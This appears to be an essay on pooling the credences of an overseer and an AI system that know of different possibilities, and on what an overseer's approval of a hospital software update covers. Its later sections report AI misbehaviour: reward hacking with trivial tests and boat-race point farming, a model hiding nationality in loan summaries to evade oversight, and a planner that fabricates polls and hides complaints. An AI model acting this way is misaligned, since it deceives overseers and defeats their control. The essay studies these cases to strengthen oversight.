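Linear pooling takes the ordinary average. If n people give a proposition X the credences P₁(X) to Pₙ(X), the group's credence is

(P₁(X) + … + Pₙ(X)) / n.

Geometric pooling works on states. It multiplies the n credences in a state s and takes the nth root,

(P₁(s) × … × Pₙ(s))^(1/n),

then divides by the total for all states so that the group's credences add up to 1. Both rules have versions that give some people more weight than others.

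Suppose one technician assigns a probability of 0.9 to "works" and 0.1 to "outage", while another assigns 0.5 to each. The linear pool gives "works" a probability of 0.7. The geometric pool starts from the geometric means, which are 0.671 for "works" and 0.224 for "outage". Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives "works" a probability of 0.75.

An advantage of geometric pooling is that when everyone learns the same fact, they get the same answer whether they pool before or after taking it into account. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) prove in *Opinion Pooling* that linear pooling has this property only in special cases, such as when the members already agreed on how likely the fact was.

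The two rules also treat zeros differently. In a geometric pool, one person's zero makes the group's credence zero whatever the others think, while in a linear pool it only lowers the average. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists this as a disadvantage of linear pooling, since no single agent can veto an undesirable outcome by giving it zero. But a veto is dangerous when the zero only means that the person hasn't thought of the possibility. If someone enters a zero for an overseer who hasn't considered that the records might be wrong, geometric pooling makes the group's credence in that possibility zero.

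### Averaging around a blank

*Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions* (Pettigrew, 2022) starts with an example in which exactly one of X, Y and Z will happen, and one of two people has no credence in Z.

| | X | Y | Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second person | 0.2 | 0.6 | blank | 0.8 |
| Average of the credences available | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.15 |
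| The same, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.130 | 0.435 | 0.435 | 1 |
| Average after filling the blank with 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1 |

Averaging the available credences gives a total of 1.15, which is incoherent. Rescaling brings the total to 1, but Pettigrew thinks the result is still wrong. The second person's credences of 0.2 and 0.6 leave 0.2 for Z, so this person is committed to that credence without having stated it. Including it in the average gives the group a credence of 0.35 in Z, instead of the 0.435 that rescaling gives. Geometric pooling has the same problem, giving Z 0.442 if the missing credence is left out and 0.334 if it is filled in first.

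Pettigrew's principle of Extension Invariance forbids this. If there is only one coherent way to extend each person's credences to everything on anyone's agenda, pooling the extended credences must give the same result as pooling the original ones.

The best-known rule for different agendas, the Coherent Approximation Principle, violates Extension Invariance. Osherson and Vardi proposed choosing the coherent credences that are closest overall to the ones people reported, for example by minimising the sum of the squared differences. In the example above, this gives 0.1125, 0.4625 and 0.425. The simple averages add up to 1.15, so the rule has to remove 0.15 in total. It takes half of that from Z because there is only one reported credence for Z and two for each of the others.

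Elkin and Pettigrew give a case with an even stranger result. Two climate scientists, Xia and Yoaav, forecast how much the sea will rise in ten years.

| | Under 1 cm | 1 to 2 cm | Over 2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia | 0.1 | 0.3 | blank (0.6 implied) |
| Yoaav | blank (0.1 implied) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Closest coherent credences | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| The same, with blanks filled first | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

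Both scientists are committed to a credence of 0.1 in a rise of under 1 cm, yet the rule gives the group 0.14.

Using another smooth measure of distance does not help. Pettigrew's proof needs only two possible outcomes. Suppose the first person reports a credence in each and the second person in only one. Filling in the second person's missing credence adds another distance to the sum. Extension Invariance requires the best compromise to stay the same, which can happen only if the compromise already minimizes the new distance. So the compromise must match the second person's credence. Similar reasoning shows that it must match the first person's too, which is impossible if they disagree.

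Pettigrew also argues that filling blanks first is more accurate. Suppose each person in the first table may or may not mention their credence in Z. The Coherent Approximation Principle gives Z a credence of 0.425 if only the first person mentions it, 0.275 if only the second does, and 0.35 if both or neither do. Filling the blanks always gives 0.35, the average of these four results. If accuracy depends on squared distance from the truth, the average of different numbers is always more accurate than those numbers are on average. So filling the blanks does better in expectation if the four cases are equally likely.

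That argument assumes that whether people report a credence in Z has nothing to do with what their credences are. This is reasonable for scientists who answered different questionnaires, but it fails when people are unaware of some possibilities. The AI system has a credence that the records are wrong because its model includes a way for this to happen, while the overseer has no such credence because she has never considered how it could happen.

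### Filling gaps with as little opinion as possible

Extension Invariance does not apply when people could fill a gap in several coherent ways. Suppose one person has a credence of 0.8 in X, another has a credence of 0.8 in Y, and neither has any other credences. Each has 0.2 left, which could go to either of the other two outcomes. Pettigrew compares several rules for such cases.

| Rule | X | Y | Z |
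|---|---|---|---|
| Stay close to the nearest coherent extension of each opinion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stay close to the furthest coherent extension of each opinion | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Choose the most even of all the possible averages | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Extend each opinion as evenly as possible, then average | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

Pettigrew finds the first three results too extreme. We would get a group credence of 0 in Z if both people had ruled Z out, and 0.2 if both had put all their remaining credence in it, but neither person did either.

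The last rule is Pettigrew's own proposal. It measures how opinionated a set of credences is by Shannon entropy, −Σ P(s) log P(s), which is highest when all states are equally likely and zero when one is certain. For each person, the rule picks the highest-entropy coherent extension that respects their evidence. Here that means splitting the spare 0.2 evenly, so the two people have credences (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The group can then use any ordinary pooling rule. Linear pooling gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), and geometric pooling gives (0.425, 0.425, 0.15).

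The proposal also works when the propositions on different agendas partly overlap. Suppose one person's only credence is 0.2 in "X or Y", and another's is 0.3 in "Y or Z". Together these propositions cover every possibility, so credences in them must add up to at least 1. These add up to only 0.5, and nobody can rescale them without knowing the credences in X, Y and Z. Splitting each person's credence evenly between the two possibilities it covers, and giving the rest to the third, yields credences in X, Y and Z of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for the first person and 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 for the second. The averages are 0.4, 0.125 and 0.475.

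Pettigrew recommends this rule for groups that count as agents in their own right, such as co-authors writing a paper or a company whose liability a court is judging. A lead author should not attribute opinions to colleagues who never formed them. Courts often judge conduct by what a prudent and cautious person would have done, and Pettigrew infers that the legal standard also requires caution in beliefs. A hospital that acts on the joint opinion of an overseer and an AI system is plausibly a group of this kind.

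### The hospital's pooled opinion

None of these papers pools the opinions of an overseer and the AI system she supervises, so the hospital figures below are new calculations. Suppose the AI system gives wrong records a credence of 0.06 and divides the rest between "works" and "outage" in the overseer's ratio of four to one. The overseer's credences of 0.8 in "works" and 0.2 in "outage" already add up to 1, so the only coherent value for her missing credence in wrong records is 0. All values in the table are on her scale.

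| | Works | Outage | Wrong records | Value of installing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer, gap filled | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 4 | Approve |
| AI system | 0.752 | 0.188 | 0.06 | −2.24 | Refuse |
| Linear pool | 0.776 | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.88 | Approve |
| Geometric pool | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 4 | Approve |

With either pooling method, she would approve an update that the AI system's credences count against. Linear pooling halves the 0.06 to 0.03, which is below the threshold of about 0.038 at which she would refuse. With linear pooling, she would refuse only if she gave the AI system's opinion more than 64% of the weight. With geometric pooling, the AI system's warning has no effect.

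The overseer has not learned that the records would not be mixed up, but someone who saw only the two completed rows might conclude that she had, and that she was therefore better informed than the AI system. *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors* (2025) studies when several agents' credences could all have come from one prior, with each agent having ruled out different possibilities. For two agents with some possibilities in common, this requires them to agree once both set aside the possibilities they don't share. The overseer and the AI system meet this condition, since each considers "works" four times as likely as "outage". So it looks as if both started with the AI system's credences and the overseer then learned that the records would not be mixed up. If she had, they should combine their evidence, rule out wrong records and install the update.

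These calculations use only the overseer's values. Pooling the AI system's values as well would add another difficulty. Elkin and Pettigrew describe groups that pool both credences and values, and whose preferences flip back and forth as the outcomes are described in more detail.

### Whether the overseer is committed to zero

Pettigrew anticipates an objection that closely fits the overseer's case. Suppose someone gives rain and sun 50% each, then thinks of mist and lowers both. Before they thought of mist, Extension Invariance would have set their credence in it to zero, although they would have given it some credence if they had thought of it.

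Pettigrew replies that the principle concerns what people's present credences commit them to, not what they would believe if they had a longer agenda. A group opinion should rest on its members' actual opinions, because hypothetical ones can bring in evidence that the members don't have. For example, perhaps only specialists in sea levels assign credences to precise amounts of rise. If a climate scientist from another field did so too, it would be because they had become a specialist and learned much more.

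This is a good reply if the aim is to record what the group thinks now. A court that asked what the hospital believed on the night of the update should not attribute to the overseer a worry she never had. The reply is less convincing if the aim is to decide whether to install the update, because her commitment to zero comes from an unexamined assumption that two outcomes cover everything. Elkin and Pettigrew themselves conclude that a group should choose its pooling rule according to what it wants the pooled credences for.

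One could also deny that she has the commitment. If credences are relative to an awareness context, as Steele and Stefánsson hold, her credences commit her only to the four-to-one ratio. She could then fill the gap with any credence below 1, so Extension Invariance would not apply.

But Pettigrew's method of filling gaps gives a very odd answer if only the ratio is fixed. Entropy is highest when wrong records have probability 1/(1 + eʰ), where h is the entropy of her original 0.8 and 0.2. Since h is about 0.50, this probability is about 0.38, and installing would be worth about −35. After linear pooling with the AI system, the probability of wrong records would still be 0.22. The answer also depends on how finely we describe the new outcome. If we split it into mixed-up allergies and mixed-up doses, their combined probability is 0.55.

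Pettigrew's rule helps by letting evidence limit the choice of probabilities. If the overseer's files show that mix-ups follow at most one update in 50, the highest-entropy assignment within that limit gives wrong records a probability of 0.02. The linear pool is then 0.04 and installing the update has an expected value of −0.16, so the group refuses. The result depends almost entirely on what counts as her evidence, and it might be easier to ask her for the probability directly.

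### Telling her first

If someone tells the overseer before pooling that the records might be wrong, she can give that possibility her own credence. The next table assumes she keeps her four-to-one ratio and the AI system stays at 0.06.

| Her credence in wrong records | Linear pool | Value of installing | Geometric pool | Value of installing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told, 0 filled in | 0.030 | 0.88 | 0 | 4 |
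| 0.01 | 0.035 | 0.36 | 0.025 | 1.42 |
| 0.02 | 0.040 | −0.16 | 0.035 | 0.38 |
| 0.03 | 0.045 | −0.68 | 0.043 | −0.42 |
| 0.06 | 0.060 | −2.24 | 0.060 | −2.24 |
| 0.10 | 0.080 | −4.32 | 0.078 | −4.08 |

Pooling without telling her gives the same result as if she had heard of wrong records and given them zero credence. Telling her first changes the linear pool from approval to refusal if she would give them a credence above about 0.017, and does the same to the geometric pool above about 0.024. So although geometric pooling gives the same result whether people learn an ordinary fact before or after pooling, the order can change the decision when one of them becomes aware of a new possibility.

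Telling her first also lets her revise the rest of her opinion. Suppose the news makes her doubt the vendor, and she now gives "works" 0.7, "outage" 0.28 and wrong records 0.02. Linearly pooling these credences with the AI system's gives 0.726, 0.234 and 0.04, which makes installing worth −1.42. Her old credences contain no information about how she would respond to the news, so no method of filling gaps in them could have predicted this revision.

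The main risk is that she copies the AI system's number. If she hears "wrong records, 0.06" and adopts 0.06, the pool looks like an agreement between two judges when it contains only one judgment. She should probably hear about the possibility, give her own credence, and then see the AI system's number.

### Multiplying evidence instead of averaging opinions

Even when the overseer and the AI system share a list of outcomes, averaging their probabilities may be the wrong way to combine what they know. In *Bayesian Group Belief*, Dietrich (2010) considers a group whose members all give a hypothesis a probability of 70%. If they all have the same information, 70% seems right for the group too. But if they started lower and each found separate evidence for the hypothesis, the group has more evidence than any one member and should be more confident. For two members, Dietrich's rule gives the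 following results.

| Credence both started from | Credence both have now | Group's credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.38 |

The rule uses each member's credence before and after seeing their private evidence. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio of the new credence to the old one shows how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis compared with its rivals. If pᵢ is a member's starting credence, πᵢ the present one and p the group's starting credence, then the group's present credence is proportional to

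p × (π₁/p₁) × … × (πₙ/pₙ).

Members do not have to describe their evidence or even understand each other's, which could be useful when an AI system's evidence is too complicated to explain. Dietrich imagines a juror who notices a suspicious smile on the defendant's face when the other jurors do not know what a suspicious smile looks like.

This is one kind of difference in awareness, but the overseer and the AI system differ in another way. Dietrich requires every member to give every hypothesis a credence above zero, before and after seeing the evidence. The overseer has no credence in the wrong-records hypothesis, so someone still has to tell her about it before the hospital can use the rule.

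The rule can then overturn a unanimous approval. Suppose both parties would start with a credence of 0.01 in wrong records, based on reports from other hospitals. The AI system then finds a weakness in the update's code, and the overseer remembers complaints from the vendor's other customers. Each raises their credence to 0.03. On the overseer's values, installing is worth 0.88 by either party's credences. Linear and geometric pooling both keep the credence at 0.03, but Dietrich's rule raises it to about 0.087, which makes installing worth −5.

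This assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, given whichever outcome is true. If the complaints were about the same weakness in the code, multiplying would count it twice, and the right figure would be closer to 0.03. Dietrich has a more complex formula for overlapping evidence. The rule also relies on each member's own assessment of how strong their evidence is. An AI system that overestimated the strength of its evidence would shift the group's credence too far, and the overseer could not correct this without examining the evidence herself, which the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

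### Merging models before merging numbers

An overseer and an AI system may disagree about a probability because they have different ideas of what causes what. In *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020), Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern combine causal models, which consist of variables and equations for how each variable depends on others. Bradley, Dietrich and List had proved that no method of merging causal graphs meets a set of arguably reasonable requirements for every possible input. Alrajeh and colleagues merge only models that are compatible with each other.

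For two models to be compatible, one must be at least as informative as the other about each variable they share, though it need not be the same model for every variable. Roughly, the more informative model may add intermediate steps, but it must agree with the other about which of the shared variables matter and what happens when someone sets them to particular values. The merged model then takes the equation for each shared variable from the model that is more informative about it.

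Alrajeh and colleagues prove that the merged model has no causal loops and preserves each original model's conclusions about its own variables, as long as background factors that only one model includes keep their usual values. People can also use the merged model to answer questions that they couldn't answer with either original, such as what would happen if someone changed a variable from each at the same time.

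Two experts on famine have incompatible opinions if one thinks political conflict causes famine only by reducing crop yields and the other thinks it causes famine directly. Both have considered conflict but disagree about how it causes famine, so their opinions can't be merged until someone finds out who is right.

The hospital's two models are incomplete, but they don't contradict each other. Suppose printouts were at hand in every outage used to build the AI system's model. That model predicts harm to patients only if the records are available but mixed up. The overseer's model predicts harm only if the software is down and the printouts are missing. Each model leaves out a factor, in effect fixing it at its usual value. If the records are correct and the printouts are at hand, both models predict no harm.

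Alrajeh and colleagues call such models partially compatible. The merged model includes both routes to harm, but its equation is undefined for a night when the printouts are missing and the records are also mixed up, because neither original model covers that case. A person could easily fill in that case, but others are harder. In another of their examples, one expert attributes disorder in prisons to corruption, lax management and prisoners' freedom to move around. Another attributes it to rapid growth in numbers, deprivation and the use of inmates to keep order. All six factors may matter, but the two models contain no information about how they combine.

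Merging models this way gives the two parties a common list of outcomes, which pooling requires, but it does not supply the credences. Alrajeh and colleagues derive probabilities for the possible merged models from how much the decision-maker trusts each expert, so the overseer would still have to judge how reliable the AI system is.

### When the less aware party should defer

*Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2020) gives conditions under which one party should adopt the other's view on a particular point. In the paper's example, a chemist who studies how a reactant forms believes that a reaction occurs whenever the amounts of two reactants add up to at least 5. A specialist in the reaction has also considered temperature, and puts the threshold at 9 in freezing conditions, 5 in cool ones and 4 in hot ones.

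The specialist can explain the chemist's results, because anyone working in a cool laboratory would see them. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore accept the specialist's equation for when the reaction occurs. But they use the chemist's equation for how temperature affects the formation of the reactant, because the specialist has not considered that effect.

Their rule is to defer on a variable to someone who has considered every influence on it that the other party considered, and whose model can account for everything the other party observed. They are cautious about explanations that are too flexible. For example, they would hesitate to merge models when one can match the other party's observations only by assuming a different background condition for almost every observation.

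The second condition protects the overseer from deferring to an AI system only because it lists more possibilities. Suppose her log contains 80 updates after which staff checked the records and found them all correct. If each update had carried a 6% risk of mixing up records, the chance of 80 clean results would be under 1%. So she should not accept the 0.06 unless something distinguishes tonight's update from the others, for example that it is the first to change how the software matches patients to their records. If so, the AI system can explain why the earlier updates caused no errors, and her lack of an opinion about wrong records is no reason to lower its figure.

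On the paper backup, the AI system should defer to her. Suppose she thinks that printouts are missing in a quarter of outages. The AI system has no estimate of this, so Pettigrew's method would split its 0.188 for "outage" evenly between the two cases. Linear pooling would then raise the share of outages without printouts from 25% to 37%. The even split is the least opinionated way to fill the gap, but averaging it with her estimate still treats it as an opinion. It would be better to pool only the two credences in "outage" and keep her estimate of how often printouts are missing.

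A single weight for each party cannot do this. Hill (2024) shows why in *Confidence, consensus and aggregation*, using the example of two central bankers considering a rise in interest rates.

| Probability of only a limited effect on | Labour market | Real estate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laura, a labour specialist | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Ray, a real estate specialist | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The two bankers each give "both" a probability of 0.09, so any linear pool does too. But if each deferred to the other's expertise and treated the two effects as independent, they would give it 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

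Hill's solution is to ask people what they believe and how confident they are in each belief. When beliefs conflict, people set aside the ones they hold with less confidence until the rest are consistent. Laura would give up her view of real estate and Ray his view of the labour market. In the hospital, the AI system could give up its assumption about printouts, and the overseer could give up her assumption that only an outage can go wrong.

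This works only if her confidence in that assumption is low, and she may be very confident in it because she has never thought of an exception. Such confidence should carry little weight, but a pooling rule treats it the same as confidence based on evidence. She can reassess her confidence once she knows about wrong records.

Deferring to the AI system also has a drawback when its figure is low. If she adopts its 0.06, she refuses the update. If its figure were 0.02 and she adopted that, she would approve the update even though only the AI system had judged the risk of mixed-up records.

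## What an overseer's approval covers

Pooling gives the hospital a joint opinion, but the AI system asked for permission, which only the overseer can give. She said yes after considering two outcomes, but the system knows of a third. Whether it has her approval depends partly on what "approval" means, and people who write about AI oversight use the word in at least three ways.

### Three verdicts on the same update

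The overseer's present verdict is based on the possibilities she now has in mind. Her informed verdict is the one she gives after hearing about others. Her ideal verdict is the one she would give if she were aware of every relevant possibility but still unsure which would happen.

Suppose she would assign a credence of 0.06 to the records being wrong if she heard about that possibility. Suppose too that the old software has a security hole that the update would close, and that neither she nor the AI system has thought of it. If she had, she would assign a credence of 0.05 to an intruder scrambling the records, an outcome she would value at −100.

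| Verdict | Install | Keep the old system | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 4 | 0 | Approve |
| Informed, after hearing of wrong records | −2.24 | 0 | Refuse |
| Ideal, with the security hole as well | −2.24 | −5 | Approve |

The present and ideal verdicts agree here only by luck. If the chance of an intrusion were 0.01, keeping the old system would be worth −1, and her ideal verdict would be to refuse.

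The hospital's file contains only the overseer's present verdict. The system can obtain an informed verdict by telling her about wrong records, or try to predict one. Neither of them can work out the ideal verdict tonight, because it depends on something neither has thought of.

### The argument from foreseen reversal

Suppose the AI system expects the overseer to refuse once she hears about wrong records. There is a simple argument that it should not act on the approval she has already given:

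1. An approval covers only what the overseer considered or knowingly left open.
2. The system foresees an outcome outside that range that would change her verdict.
3. Telling her about it is cheap compared with what is at stake.
4. So the system lacks her approval for this update, and should tell her before it acts.

Doctors face a similar problem when they ask for a patient's consent. The leading British case is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery had diabetes, and there was a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor did not mention this risk, believing that most diabetic women who heard of it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. She therefore relied on a consent that she expected Mrs Montgomery to withdraw if she knew of the risk. The baby was injured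 during the birth. The court held that the doctor should have told Mrs Montgomery, who would probably have chosen a caesarean.

Under the court's rule, a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. The court took the second part of this test from an Australian case in which a patient who was already blind in one eye faced a risk of blindness in the other.

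### How much an approval covers

The court required doctors to disclose risks without waiting to be asked, because a patient may not know there is anything to ask about. Similarly, the overseer did not ask about mixed-up records because she had not thought of them, so the system cannot treat her silence as acceptance of the risk.

The claim that approval covers only what the overseer considered or left open is plausible only for outcomes that matter to her decision, which are roughly those picked out by the test of material risk. Applied to all outcomes, the claim would void almost every approval, because nobody considers every effect an update might have, such as a different typeface on the login page. The system couldn't solve this by disclosing every outcome, because the list would be too long to read.

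Decision theory can make part of that test exact. If a new outcome has credence q and value v, and the credences of the other two outcomes keep their ratio, installing is worth 4(1 − q) + qv. A new outcome with a credence of 0.01 reverses the overseer's verdict only if its value is below −396, while one worth −1, such as a slow login, would need a credence above 0.8. The UK Supreme Court warned that materiality cannot be reduced to percentages, because it also depends on the nature of the risk, the benefits and the alternatives. The formula includes some of these factors through v. But the overseer has not yet valued an outcome she has never considered, so the system has to guess v and should leave a generous margin for error.

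Checking outcomes one at a time can also mislead. Suppose the system knows of four separate faults, each with a credence of 0.01 and a value of −100. Installing is still worth 2.96 when only one fault is counted, so a system that checked each fault alone would mention none of them. Counting all four lowers the value to −0.16, and the overseer would refuse if she knew about them.

What she "knowingly left open" also needs limits. The court accepted that a patient may choose not to hear about risks, and an overseer may likewise say that updates go wrong in ways she can't foresee and that she wants this one anyway. Suppose she reserved a probability of 0.02 for surprises, valued at −100, which made installing worth 1.92. Her approval probably doesn't cover wrong records if the system gives that outcome alone a probability of 0.06, because she accepted a small unknown risk and the system has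 identified a larger one. She could tell the system that she doesn't want to hear about surprises of any size, but then she would be handing it the decision.

### How sure the system must be, and what telling her costs

Mrs Montgomery's doctor testified that her patient would "no doubt" have requested a caesarean. An AI system will rarely be so sure of what its overseer would decide. It may assign a probability of 0.06 to the records being wrong and expect the overseer to refuse, but she would still approve if she settled on a probability below about 0.038.

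The system does not need to be sure that she would refuse. Suppose a phone call is worth −0.1 to her on her scale of values, and that if she refused, it would be because she now valued installing at −2.24. If the system thinks she would refuse with probability p, the call gains her 2.24p on average, which outweighs the 0.1 once p is above about 0.045. So a one-in-twenty chance of changing her mind is enough to justify the call. The legal test is similarly undemanding, since it requires only that the patient would attach significance to the risk, not that she would change her decision. The argument from foreseen reversal therefore covers only the clearest cases in which a system should speak up.

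Disclosure can be difficult or harmful. The court allowed doctors to proceed without it in an emergency when the patient is unconscious, and to withhold information that would seriously harm the patient's health, though not to prevent a choice they disagree with. Similarly, a hospital might allow its AI system to install an update without asking if intruders were already attacking the old software and nobody could reach the overseer. That exception doesn't apply tonight, because she is at her desk. The court also considered the objection that consultations are too short for such discussions, and replied that the law has to make hurried doctors pause.

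The conclusion that the system "lacks her approval" may still be too strong. *Montgomery* was a negligence case, and in negligence a patient who consented can still sue over what the doctor left out. Whether her approval is absent or only defective matters for assigning blame afterwards, but in either case the system should tell her what it left out before it acts.

A system can use this argument to justify holding back, but never to justify going ahead. If the overseer had refused the update, and the system expected her to approve it on learning of the security hole, it should tell her about the hole rather than install the update without her approval. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that makes this mistake on a large scale. It designs a city in which every neighbourhood has the same layout, fabricates polls in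 favour of the plan and hides the complaints. It believes that people would agree "if they knew better", although it also knows that they would object if they had all the relevant information. In effect, it uses an ideal verdict it has made up to override an informed verdict it could have asked for.

### Agents that seek approval

Several proposals for safe AI depend on human approval, but they do not all require the same judgment from the human. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014 as an alternative to agents that pursue a goal. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent picks the action *a* that maximises V(*a*), the extent to which its human operator would consider *a* good "upon reflection". Such an agent would install the update if it expected the overseer, after thinking it over, to rate installing above the alternatives,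 whereas a goal-directed system would install it if it expected good results by its own measure.

The words "upon reflection" put V somewhere between the informed verdict and the ideal one, and unawareness makes it hard to say where. A few hours of thought might remind the overseer of the mix-up she dealt with ten years ago, but they would not reveal a weakness in code she has never seen. Someone would have to tell her about it. The agent also has to predict her rating, so it maximises its own estimate of V, based on the possibilities it is aware of. The hospital's system would therefore miss any worry about the printouts.

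A tested descendant of the idea manages with present verdicts. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it. Ordinarily an action earns credit for all the rewards that follow it, so the agent can learn a long plan that nobody else understands. Under MONA, the agent learns to maximise only

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward for action a in situation s, and r^A is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the action led to. A step that prepares some trick therefore earns nothing extra unless she can see a point in it.

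In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. Under ordinary training it learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. Under MONA it did not, and although its measured reward was lower, its code did better on a separate set of good tests. The overseer did not have to anticipate the trick. This is an advantage when she is unaware of some possibilities, because she cannot approve a plan in advance if nobody has thought of it. For the same reason, the agent also won't learn good plans that would surprise her. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which top players first took for a blunder.

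However, MONA prevents only tricks that need more than one step. Installing the update takes only one, and the overseer would now reward it because she has not thought of one of its outcomes. Training can make this worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

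The overseer could get the forecast from someone better informed, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. But Farquhar and colleagues illustrate a danger with another of their experiments, in which a model summarises loan applications and is not supposed to use the applicant's nationality. Traders might notice that the model had hidden the nationality in its summary and predict a high reward without mentioning the trick. The overseer would then have a better forecast but still be unaware of the trick, so she would approve something she did not understand. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) suggests medicine as a field in which clinicians could inform the approval, but warns that such approval is hard to construct because medical situations have so many features.

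### Knowing what the system knows

Shah and colleagues define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. They argue that people could rule it out if they knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced its output and always correctly endorsed the output. For instance, if a plan has harmful side effects, the overseer can ask the system to describe them. "Knew" here includes habits that the system learned in training but could not put into words, much as a person's decisions may reflect biases they can't describe.

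The condition on knowledge would deal with wrong records, because the system's model includes them, but not with the security hole. Shah and colleagues say that informed oversight does not address accidental harms the system did not know about, which they class as mistakes that need other precautions. Even if both conditions were met, the hospital would get a verdict informed by a single list of possibilities, which could still be incomplete.

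An overseer's approval can be mistaken even after she learns of a new outcome. She may misjudge its value or overlook what it implies for the outcomes she already knew about. Amplified oversight, a related approach, therefore aims for the feedback a person would give if they understood all of the system's reasons and had unlimited ability to reflect. This feedback is close to an ideal verdict, except that the possibilities still come from the system.

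Arbital's *Informed oversight* calls the problem a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents, even when the overseer is smarter than the agent. Intelligence alone doesn't tell her what the agent has noticed about a particular action. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, discusses training an agent to maximise the overseer's rating of its action plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. This helps only up to a point, because a good explanation can lower the rating. In the installation example, mentioning wrong records could cut the overseer's value for installing from 4 to −2.24, so a system trained this way might gain by withholding them.

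### Approval as an incomplete contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares instructions to an AI system with contracts between people. A complete contract would specify the reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts never do, partly because the people who write them can't predict or even imagine every circumstance. The same is true of reward functions, the rules that score an AI system's behaviour. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that earned points and never finish the race.

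People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine hiring someone to carry boxes across a room under a contract that pays per box and does not mention vases. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, because everyone would understand the contract to implicitly forbid breaking things. A robot given the same contract as its reward function would knock the vase over.

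On this view, the overseer's approval is a judgment she makes now, with implied conditions. "Install it tonight" plausibly includes "but not if you discover that it may mix up the records", whether or not she thought of that. These conditions come from what people in hospitals generally expect of one another, so the conclusion doesn't depend on her unspoken thoughts. It also supports the argument from foreseen reversal.

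Implied terms work best where expectations are clear. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that the vase may be sacred, or that the boxes may hold equipment that injured patients urgently need. They therefore want AI systems to learn to predict how a community would judge an action, rather than follow a fixed list of its values. People may have no settled expectations about a new kind of software fault, in which case the system would have to predict a judgment that nobody has made yet. Someone also has to notice a gap before anyone can fill it, so a worker who never saw the vase would break it whatever the implied terms.

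Another remedy, borrowed from contracts, is to leave a gap on purpose and renegotiate when more information arrives. The overseer could approve the update on condition that the system comes back to her if it finds an outcome they have not discussed. She could then make an informed judgment about that outcome, at least if the system recognises that it is new to her.

### Asking for the verdict again

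Nobody has tested the following illustrative procedure in this form. The AI system first looks for possibilities that could change the overseer's verdict, alone or together, and tells her about them without giving its own estimates. It asks how likely and how bad she thinks each one would be. It then shows her its estimates and reasons, asks what it has missed, and asks for her verdict again.

Tonight the system mentions wrong records but leaves out the slow login. Suppose she values an outage at −10 if the wards have their printouts and −50 if they don't. If printouts are missing in a quarter of outages, the average is the −20 she started with.

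| Stage | Her response | Value of installing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the procedure | Considers "works" and "outage" | 4 |
| Hears that the records could be mixed up | Credence 0.02, value −100 | 1.92 |
| Sees the system's 0.06 and its reason | Raises her credence to 0.03 | 0.88 |
| The system asks what it has missed | "The printouts may not be on the wards" | 0.88 |
| She calls the wards, and the printouts are there | Outage now worth −10 | 2.82 |
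| She calls the wards, and the printouts are missing | Outage now worth −50 | −4.94 |

The system predicted that wrong records would make her refuse, but they did not. Her final verdict depends on the printouts, which she brought up herself. Telling her about wrong records was still worthwhile, because if she approves, her approval covers them. If she refuses, the system learns of a consideration its model lacked.

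It should mention possibilities on both sides. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists "epistemic access" as a condition of effective oversight, meaning that overseers know enough about the system and understand the consequences of their own interventions. Refusing the update is also an intervention, so she should hear about any faults in the old system that could matter. The procedure produces an informed verdict but can't guarantee an ideal one, because neither party has thought of the security hole and the questions would bring it to mind only by chance.

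The system should also ask for the new verdict only once, unless something else comes to light. British guidance, which the UK Supreme Court quoted, lets doctors recommend a treatment but not pressure the patient to accept it. A system that kept answering a refusal with more considerations in favour of the update would be pressuring the overseer, even if all of them were true.

### Who chooses what to mention

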